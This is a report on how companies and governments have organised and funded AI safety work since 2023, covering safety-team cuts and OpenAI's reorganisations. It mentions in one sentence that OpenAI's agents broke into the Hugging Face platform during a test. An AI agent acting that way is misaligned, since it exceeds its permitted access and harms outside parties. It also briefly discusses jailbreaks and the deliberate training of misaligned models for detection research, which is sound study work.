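# How governments and companies have organised AI safety since 2023

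## What counts as a safety function, and what existed before 2023

AI safety, as an organised activity, is the work companies and governments do to find and reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns general-purpose models, programs that learn from very large collections of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. Such a model may give a patient false advice, help a criminal write malicious software, or act against its developer's instructions. The companies employ staff to deal with these harms, and since 2023 governments have set up institutes, passed laws and held a series of international summits.

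### Models, developers and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The term is relative, so a model can leave the frontier when a rival releases a better one. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models as a subset of general-purpose models. Generality refers to the range of tasks a model can do, while "frontier" refers to how it compares with its contemporaries.

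Lawmakers mostly use computing power to decide which AI models to regulate, because they want a measure they can check. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI companies, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including later rounds of training. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of that. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

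The companies that made commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) set no numerical threshold and defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability. This keeps the definition current, but nobody can apply it with confidence to a model that does not exist yet, whereas a developer knows its computing budget before training starts. California's legislators kept the computing threshold and told a state department to review it every year from 2027. This report uses "frontier" in the capability sense, except when discussing a particular law.

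An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In an uplift study, for instance, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another with only the internet, and the difference in their results measures what the model adds. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to find its weak points. An audit, by contrast, checks whether an organisation or system conforms to standards or policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict what a model will do in the real world.

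Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which 62 to 87 per cent, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that independent pre-release audits with suitable access would reduce the risk, and 98 per cent considered such audits technically feasible. In California, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give testers access before publishing the report required for a release.

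### Resources, information and authority

A safety function is the people, budget and decision rights an organisation sets aside for finding and reducing harm from its own products. The term is wider than "safety team" because the work may be spread over several departments with other names, and a team with "safety" in its name may do very little of it.

An organisation can give its safety function resources, information and authority, and it can give any of these without the others. Resources are staff, money and computing power. Safety teams need computing power because testing a large model means running it many thousands of times, on chips that the product teams also want. Information is access to plans and to models, including unreleased ones. Authority is the right to delay or stop a release.

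The European Commission's chapter lists staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge as resources that companies should allocate to the people responsible for risk. Information is worth treating separately because money does not buy it. A team of a hundred may learn of a launch only after the date is fixed, while an auditor with two assistants may be entitled to read everything. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort what an auditor might see into four grades: structural information (organisation charts and policies), procedural information (internal reports and the design of controls), operational information (staff interviews and incident records), and technical information (model evaluations, logs and code). An auditor with only structural information can tell whether a company has a rule,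 but can tell little about whether its staff follow it.

Authority is the easiest of the three to mistake for something else. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, presents two parts of the EU code together in its material on risk governance. Companies promise in one part to base go/no-go decisions on whether the risk is acceptable, and in the other to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and giving assurance about risk. At larger companies, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, which guards against conflicts of interest. But none of the four role descriptions includes a personal veto, so a company could fill every post and still leave the decision to release with its chief executive.

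The same three questions apply to every body described in later sections: what resources it has, what it can see, and what it can stop. They apply even to government institutes, which don't literally fit the definition of a safety function because they have no products of their own.

### Four hard cases

A content moderation team at a social network, which removes posts and suspends accounts, counts as a safety function because it deals with harm that reaches people through the company's product. Moderators can act on posts and users, but they seldom decide whether a feature ships. If the same company launches a chatbot, the moderators are part of the chatbot's safety function only if the company has assigned them to deal with its output and given them access to the conversations they would need to read.

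A security team's work guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, also counts as a safety function, though its other work, such as guarding the payroll, does not. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, outside the developer's monitoring. The other safeguards therefore depend on this protection. Gomez and colleagues point out that controls built into the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, do nothing to prevent theft of the weights. This is a stronger argument than the one for leaving the team out, which is that a company would pay for the protection even if it cared only about its trade secrets. California law also treats securing weights as a safety matter. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and a theft that leads to death or injury is a "critical safety incident".

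A research group that publishes on safety but has no say over releases is the most debatable of the four. It has resources, often generous ones, and may have early access to models. If it studies its employer's own models and its results reach somebody who can act on them, it is part of the safety function, even though others make the decisions. If it works on general theory or on other companies' models, its work is valuable but falls outside the definition. Its publications alone are not enough to decide whether it qualifies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), an analysis of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, describes corporate research teams moving closer to product teams and companies keeping more findings internal. A group that publishes less may have lost its independence or gained influence over the product, and outsiders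 cannot tell which.

The last case is the outside tester that a developer hires, such as METR, which tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, or Irregular, which specialises in cyber-attack. The tester is not part of the developer's safety function, although the contract and its budget are. It sees only what the contract allows and can at most advise against a release. An outside tester is not necessarily independent, either. The European Commission's chapter reserves the term "independent external" for those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, a standard that a small firm living on one client's fees would struggle to meet. An outsourced internal auditor is also a contractor, but it counts as part of the safety function because it has a standing brief to examine the company's controls and reports directly to its board.

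### Safety, security, ethics, and trust and safety

Four professional communities deal with harm from AI, and their names overlap in confusing ways. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes to separate two of them, AI safety and AI security, by intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, such as harm from a design flaw or a badly specified goal, and AI security as resilience against deliberate attack. The paper compares this to the difference between a message garbled by noise on the line and one altered by an enemy. A checksum catches the noise, but an enemy can recompute the checksum, so protecting against deliberate changes requires cryptography.

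Many people use "safety" more broadly. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse, which includes many things Lin and colleagues would call security. The broad sense better fits most company teams and government institutes, and this report uses it.

AI ethics, or responsible AI, grew out of concern about bias, discrimination and accountability in systems already in use. The two names differ slightly in meaning. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Stamos (2026) repeats Murat Durmus's quip that ethics is about not being evil and responsible AI is "about not getting sued". Companies tend to prefer "responsible AI" as the name for their own departments.

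Trust and safety, which deals with harmful content and conduct on a service, is the oldest of the four as a company function. A practitioner interviewed by Tews (2026) in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* traces it back more than twenty years to firms like eBay, where "trust" meant that a buyer could rely on a seller. The Atlantic Council (2023) found no single definition that holds for everyone. One existing definition describes people who cause harm by "often using products the way they are designed to work", which distinguishes trust and safety from security, where an attacker usually has to break something. According to Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, the function can sit inside or outside the legal department, and its staff include lawyers, engineers, social workers and former police officers.

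Suppose a chatbot gives a user working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The staff who first look at the incident have to describe it, and their description largely determines who will deal with it.

| How staff describe the incident | Label | Likely owner | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answered a plain question that it should have refused | AI safety | The team that trains the model's refusals | More training, then new evaluations |
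| The user disguised the request to get past the refusals (a "jailbreak") | AI security | Security staff or the red team | A filter against the technique |
| A customer with a history of such requests finally succeeded | Trust and safety | The team that enforces the terms of use | A closed account, perhaps a report to the police |
| Nobody asked before launch who might get hurt | Responsible AI | The policy or review department | A stricter review of new products |

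All four descriptions may be true of the same conversation. A fifth may apply at companies with a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. The incident may be evidence that the model has crossed a capability threshold, in which case it concerns whoever decides on releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies, which set thresholds for capabilities including help with biological weapons.

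The label also affects how serious the incident looks. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, suggest that the difference in aims helps explain a dispute over whether jailbreaks matter. Someone who judges a jailbreak by its consequences may be unconcerned if the same instructions are in any university library, while someone whose job is to protect the system would still consider it a failed control.

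Some evidence suggests that the label given to safety work affects which team receives the work and the money, though part of it is thin. ActiveFence, a company that sells trust and safety services, recounts that in early 2023 a client at a large multinational set aside budget for the safety of generative AI, then found that the task had gone to a new responsible AI department. ActiveFence has an interest in that story, but it is plausible that work could move to a team without the relevant expertise. The World Economic Forum (2024) noted that AI teams working on datasets might not know the established procedures for handling illegal content.

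A government example is better documented. Meyer (2025) reported that the British AI Safety Institute at first worked partly on bias and misinformation. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wrote to Parliament that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in the department would handle, and announced a new team to work on criminal misuse (Kyle, 2025).

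### Public institutions at the start of 2023

Before 2023, governments had produced principles, a draft law and a handbook. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries initially signed up to them. The principles, which are not legally binding, call for AI that is transparent, accountable, robust and respectful of human rights.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices and set strict requirements for "high-risk" applications, such as software for screening job applicants. This approach suited single-purpose products better than general-purpose models, whose developers cannot know every use in advance. In December 2022 the member states' governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the Act, but the European Parliament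 had not yet agreed on its own version. The Act did not become law until 2024.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four activities: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations can adopt as much of it as they like. China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered media, took effect the same month. Unlike the NIST framework, they were binding, but they dealt with content and not with what the most capable models might be able to do.

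Before 2023, no government had a body for testing frontier models. NIST had long tested commercial face recognition software, but it had no equivalent programme for large language models. Companies were hardly better equipped to check themselves. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) observed that medium-sized research labs usually had no internal audit team. Some outside testing took place by invitation. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI chose more than fifty external experts in fields such as biology and cybersecurity to try to make it misbehave. The first publicly backed AI safety institute opened in Britain that November, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

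## How technology companies staffed and funded safety work before frontier AI teams

Safety teams at technology companies are usually cost centres, meaning that they spend money without bringing in revenue of their own. The main benefit of their work, such as checking a hiring tool for racial bias or removing abusive posts, is preventing harm. Managers tend to expand these teams after a scandal or a new law, and to shrink them when profits fall or a rival pulls ahead. Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta all cut or reorganised safety teams between 2020 and 2023.

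### Who controls the money

Much of what outsiders know about how these teams worked comes from three interview studies. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd attended industry meetings and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most of the interviewees had jobs that involved ethics. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, then ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and industry events.

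The samples are small and lean towards people who wanted their companies to change. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the people they spoke to worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. One, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

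The three studies describe budgeting in much the same way. Executives set launch dates, often with investors' expectations in mind, and product managers divide up the time and money available before launch. Ethics staff seldom have much of either. If a skewed dataset needs relabelling, they may have to persuade the product manager to pay for it from the project's budget. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it without a team. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for release.

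Companies judge their staff by numbers such as revenue, clicks and monthly users, none of which measure prevented harm. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had interned at a company whose business depended on user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Any preventive work would find this standard hard to meet. If a team delays a launch by a month and nothing goes wrong, the product manager can calculate the lost revenue, but nobody can tell whether the delay prevented a scandal.

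Some staff get around this by talking about quality. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when making a product safer also makes it better, as when fixing a speech recogniser that fails for some accents. But the approach is much less useful when the harmful feature is popular.

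Product teams can overrule safety staff because the product manager answers for the launch and the safety staff only advise. Product teams also tend to ask for advice late, sometimes after training the model, when the only useful advice may be to start again. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to have a veto that commercial considerations could not override.

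Without formal authority, safety staff rely on personal relationships, so frequent reorganisations are especially disruptive for them. One intern had three bosses in three months. After each change, staff may have to find out again which engineers are sympathetic and who on a team has influence.

### What later research confirms and corrects

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people working in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies. This fits what Metcalf and colleagues heard in 2019, that companies discuss ethics only once they are confident of surviving.

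The review also shows that lone volunteers are less typical of responsible AI work than they were in 2019. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, established procedures for fairness testing, and staff whose performance targets include documentation. However, staff still report that far fewer people work on responsible AI than on core development, and that deadlines leave time only for superficial tests.

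The agreement of 120 papers is weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so much of the literature reports similar people's answers to similar questions. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, one of the companies whose record is in dispute. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues call for research on frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the organisational problems may differ.

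*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) complicates the cost-centre explanation. The researchers joined a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI procedures, and planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on meetings and interviewing five people, they concluded that the bigger problem was that staff felt the procedures had little to do with them and resisted using them. The study covers a single organisation, but it suggests that a larger budget would not have been enough, because data scientists could still believe their own model was exempt.

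### The cuts of 2020 to 2023

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, which the company disputes. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. On the same day, according to Fortune (2021), the head of Google's research division acknowledged that the company should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity". Google had just put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the teams. The reorganisation took the Ethical AI group away from Samy Bengio, a manager whom Gebru and Mitchell considered an ally, and he resigned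 that April (Fortune, 2021).

In May 2021 Croak said that her team would double to 200 researchers. She also said that chief executive Sundar Pichai had committed to a larger operating budget for a team that evaluates code and products (Mickle, 2021, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*). A year later Google would not give Tech Brew figures for either staff or funding (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022). Alex Hanna, a researcher who had left that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that the teams and the investment were still growing, and a colleague said the merger had given the work clearer leadership and more visibility.

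Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, told Tech Brew that no other part of Google had to get an ethics review from the division. He thought the company was heading in the right direction, and said that some teams, such as YouTube and Safe Search, did ask for reviews. Unlike other product teams, these teams had a reason to seek advice because customers complained to them when something went wrong.

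Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. It had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Most of the others had moved elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Saving seven salaries is very unlikely to have been the main reason, because Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year, so even a short delay would cost far more than the team did.

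The team had warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool built on an OpenAI model, could imitate living artists, and suggested blocking their names as prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

Microsoft responded to the closure by saying that its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing. Neowin's *Microsoft goes into more detail on how it plans to regulate* quotes the company's explanation that experience of "the most effective organizational structures" had guided the decision. Staffing figures partly support Microsoft's claim about investment. Its *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The total then rose to 400, more than half of them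 full time, though Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) noted that the increase included existing employees as well as new hires. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critique by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that this staffing amounted to at most 4 per cent of Microsoft's AI workforce. The estimate is rough because it combines a guess at full-time equivalents with an outside count of AI staff from the year before. Microsoft and its critics may both be right, since more people had responsible AI in their job descriptions but the company had closed a team that worked directly with product designers.

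After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company cut its trust and safety staff by a third, its safety engineers by 80 per cent and the moderators it employed directly by more than half. X Corp., as Twitter was renamed, gave these figures to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published them in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Twitter also dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors. Musk defended the company-wide layoffs by saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. He later told the BBC that total staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. If that is right, the company lost about 80 per cent of its staff overall, a similar share to its safety engineers but a much larger one than trust and safety as a whole.

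In September 2022, with its share price and profits falling, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had looked for ethical problems in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A Meta spokesperson was unavailable for comment (Fortune, 2022). Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, a statement for the international meeting held in Britain at the start of November 2023, said that the company continued to invest in its Responsible AI team. On 18 November Reuters (2023) reported that Meta was dispersing that team. Most members went to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, though Meta gave no numbers. The company said the move would bring them closer to product development and that they would keep working to prevent harm.

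Falling profits explain Meta's first reorganisation and, if one accepts Musk's account, the layoffs at Twitter, while at Microsoft the pressure came from an opportunity. The cost-centre explanation covers these three cases reasonably well, because a team with no revenue is vulnerable both when money is short and when speed is valuable. It explains little about Google, which promised more money and clashed with its own researchers over what criticism they could publish. The record is also biased towards closures, because the press reports them but seldom covers a company adding reviewers.

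### Why security and privacy had firmer support

According to Metcalf and colleagues, the people who "own" ethics in a company, unlike those who own security or legal affairs, inherited no established practices or ways of measuring their work. They also had no clear outside requirements to point to.

Information security failures are easier to measure than many other harms, partly because of law. In 2002 California passed the first American data breach notification law, which requires companies to tell people when an intruder has obtained their personal data. Executives can therefore see when a breach happened, how many people it affected and what it cost, and compare that with the cost of preventing the next one. A biased ranking algorithm may do damage for years without any comparable event. Security also protects the company's own property, so companies would spend some money on it even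 without a legal requirement.

Privacy is the better test of what law can do, because companies often profit from using personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also requires companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer and provide the resources the officer needs. The officer reports directly to top management, and companies may not dismiss them for doing the job. No law gave the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team similar protection. However, data protection officers advise and monitor, and the regulation gives them no veto over products.

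In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, privacy was the main concern practitioners raised, and they connected it with the GDPR and California's privacy act. All four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns found privacy at the top. These rankings measure attention, so they are only indirect evidence about budgets.

### Does legal liability secure resources?

Many people who do this work believe that companies fund safety because of legal liability, and that moral conviction has little to do with it. One informant told Metcalf and colleagues that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics passes from engineers who care about it to boards and general counsels, who in some countries are liable for violations. Deng and colleagues found that staff often cite regulatory risk when they ask for money, and that a law can help them even before it takes effect. Microsoft's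 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that the company reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rebuilt its internal standard. Where the law was unclear, an interviewee told Ali and colleagues, it was hard to convince anyone that the company needed to act.

But pressures other than legislation have also produced budgets. Nearly all of Metcalf and colleagues' informants said outside criticism was a main reason their jobs existed. Rakova and colleagues heard of staff who asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Google promised to double its team after a scandal, though no new law required it. Customers can have the same effect. Some studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe work on explaining AI decisions that gained support once buyers asked for it. Microsoft's responsible AI staff grew from 2017 to 2023,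 before the EU passed its AI Act, although the company could anticipate the law for the last two of those years.

Safety work depends most on personal conviction when it is just starting. The volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study did this work unpaid, sometimes at a risk to their careers, and in several companies their findings led to a funded team. But conviction is a poor basis for a permanent team, because volunteers burn out or leave. Several of the people interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020.

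A stronger objection to relying on liability is that it may lead companies to spend money on paperwork. Deng and colleagues review studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or assigned staff who knew how to do it. The review connects this with older research by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who showed that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by expanding personnel departments and procedures that could become detached from real reform. Courts may accept such procedures as evidence of diligence even when little has changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in corporate privacy work.

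Legal risk can justify hiring a safety team, but it can also make a company less willing to look for problems or to let the team write down what it finds. Platformer points out that a safety team's written warning may surface in a lawsuit, where the other side can demand internal documents. A cautious lawyer might prefer that the Microsoft team's memo on Bing Image Creator, which plainly described the threat to artists, did not exist.

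Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose research on corporate privacy Rakova and colleagues summarise, found that broad and ambiguous rules could give privacy staff more autonomy and power, because companies had to rely on their professional judgement about what the rules required. Privacy staff also needed the board's attention and people with privacy expertise inside the business units. Their employers knew they had a duty but were unsure how to meet it, so they needed an expert. The interviewee who blamed unclear law for her lack of support worked for a company that could doubt whether it had a duty at all, and a company in that position can put off the expense.

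## Safety teams at frontier developers: one central team or many embedded ones

A frontier developer can create a central safety team, with its own head, staff and budget, to work on the risks from all the company's models, or it can place safety staff inside research and product groups, where they answer to the managers of those groups. Most companies do some of both. For example, the people who test whether each new model can help with biological weapons may form a central team, while the engineers who train the model to refuse such requests work in the group that builds it.

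A central safety team is not necessarily independent. If its head reports to the head of research, the executive who sets its budget is also responsible for finishing new models. Discussions of AI companies often treat "central" and "independent" as the same thing, which makes the history of OpenAI's safety teams harder to follow.

### OpenAI's teams since 2023

Dave Willner, who ran trust and safety at OpenAI, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a digest of reporting by The Information, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing advanced models safely, Preparedness assessed the models' risks, and Superalignment worked on future AI more intelligent than people.

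In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, for systems much smarter than humans. It admitted that nobody knew how to do this. The usual methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI expected them to fail on such systems. The team therefore planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a huge scale. Before trusting this system, the researchers would search it automatically for bad behaviour. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their techniques detected the misalignment.

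Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. In November 2023 Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work and formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and set out a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

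OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, was closer to a policy unit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single system as smart as any person. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as thinking about policies that would help both the company and society at large. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned.

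A month earlier Altman had announced another team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its seven members promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls the team Superalignment's successor, but the two are similar mostly in name. OpenAI moved the seven members to other teams in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. He told colleagues in July that he was leaving.

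### The promise of 20 per cent

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. This was a fixed amount of computing power, so it would not grow as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, for example, it would have to dedicate 20 units by July 2027, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If it were using 1,000 units a year by 2026, those 5 would be 0.5% of the total.

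Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20 per cent. It got its computing power from the ordinary company budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but according to these sources executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to fire Altman, and one said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

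This is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The team existed for only ten months of the four years. On an even schedule, it would have been due about 4 of the 20 percentage points in that time, which is compatible with "nowhere near 20". One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how the company would calculate the figure. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

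Members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its pledge of computing power for safety work. On 1 August 2024, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the pledge as a commitment of at least 20 per cent of computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators much the same, and added that it had never meant the computing power for one team only.

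The original announcement partly supports OpenAI on that last point. The company called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. Altman's version widened the purpose to safety in general, which makes the target far easier to reach if routine testing of each new chatbot counts. OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the pledge as first written, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether it has done so without an agreed way of measuring it.

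### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness lasted longer than OpenAI's other specialised teams, though its leaders kept changing. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and later left the post. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head, who would run the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework, and would develop threat models, test capabilities and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The post was in the Safety Systems organisation, so Preparedness was already part of a larger department. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job.

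In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new structure in a memo seen by Zeff, a reporter for Wired. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

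In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, within weeks of the company's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had assigned biological risk, cyber-attack and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, after the site published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

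Both sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro has moved to a narrower job, studying AI that improves itself, and OpenAI mentioned no new head of Preparedness between the research leaders and Jain in its statement. If a team needs its own leader, this supports the Financial Times's account. But the research leaders all report to Jain, whose whole job is safety, so OpenAI has not scattered them among product groups. The company seems to have removed a layer of management while continuing the work.

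Press counts of the safety teams OpenAI has dissolved are unreliable. In July, The Next Web listed three teams, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August it again listed three, but with Preparedness in place of Mission Alignment. OpenAI has certainly closed three teams, and a fourth if the Financial Times is right. The trust and safety division, which it replaced in 2023, could count as a fifth. These counts also mix different kinds of work. AGI Readiness dealt largely with policy and Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose, so OpenAI has certainly closed one group that studied or tested models, and perhaps two. Safety Systems, the largest part of the 2023 arrangement to survive under its own name, rarely appears in the counts because OpenAI has not closed it.

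### Independence and a view of the whole

Supporters of a central team argue that safety staff judge a model more candidly when the manager who decides their pay and promotion is not also trying to launch it. According to The Next Web, critics of the July reorganisation said that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

Superalignment is an awkward example for this argument because being a separate team gave it little independence without control of a budget. It had a co-founder at its head and a public promise of resources, but it still could not get the chips it asked for, because the executives who allocated them also had products to train. Its standing depended heavily on Sutskever. After he left, Kahn's sources said, nobody remaining on the team had enough political capital to win the argument over computing power.

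One benefit of being separate was that people inside the company could see what Superalignment was refused, and six of them could describe it to a reporter, because the team had its own leaders, members and budget requests. If the same 25 researchers had been spread over ten groups, each refusal would have looked like an ordinary disagreement about priorities.

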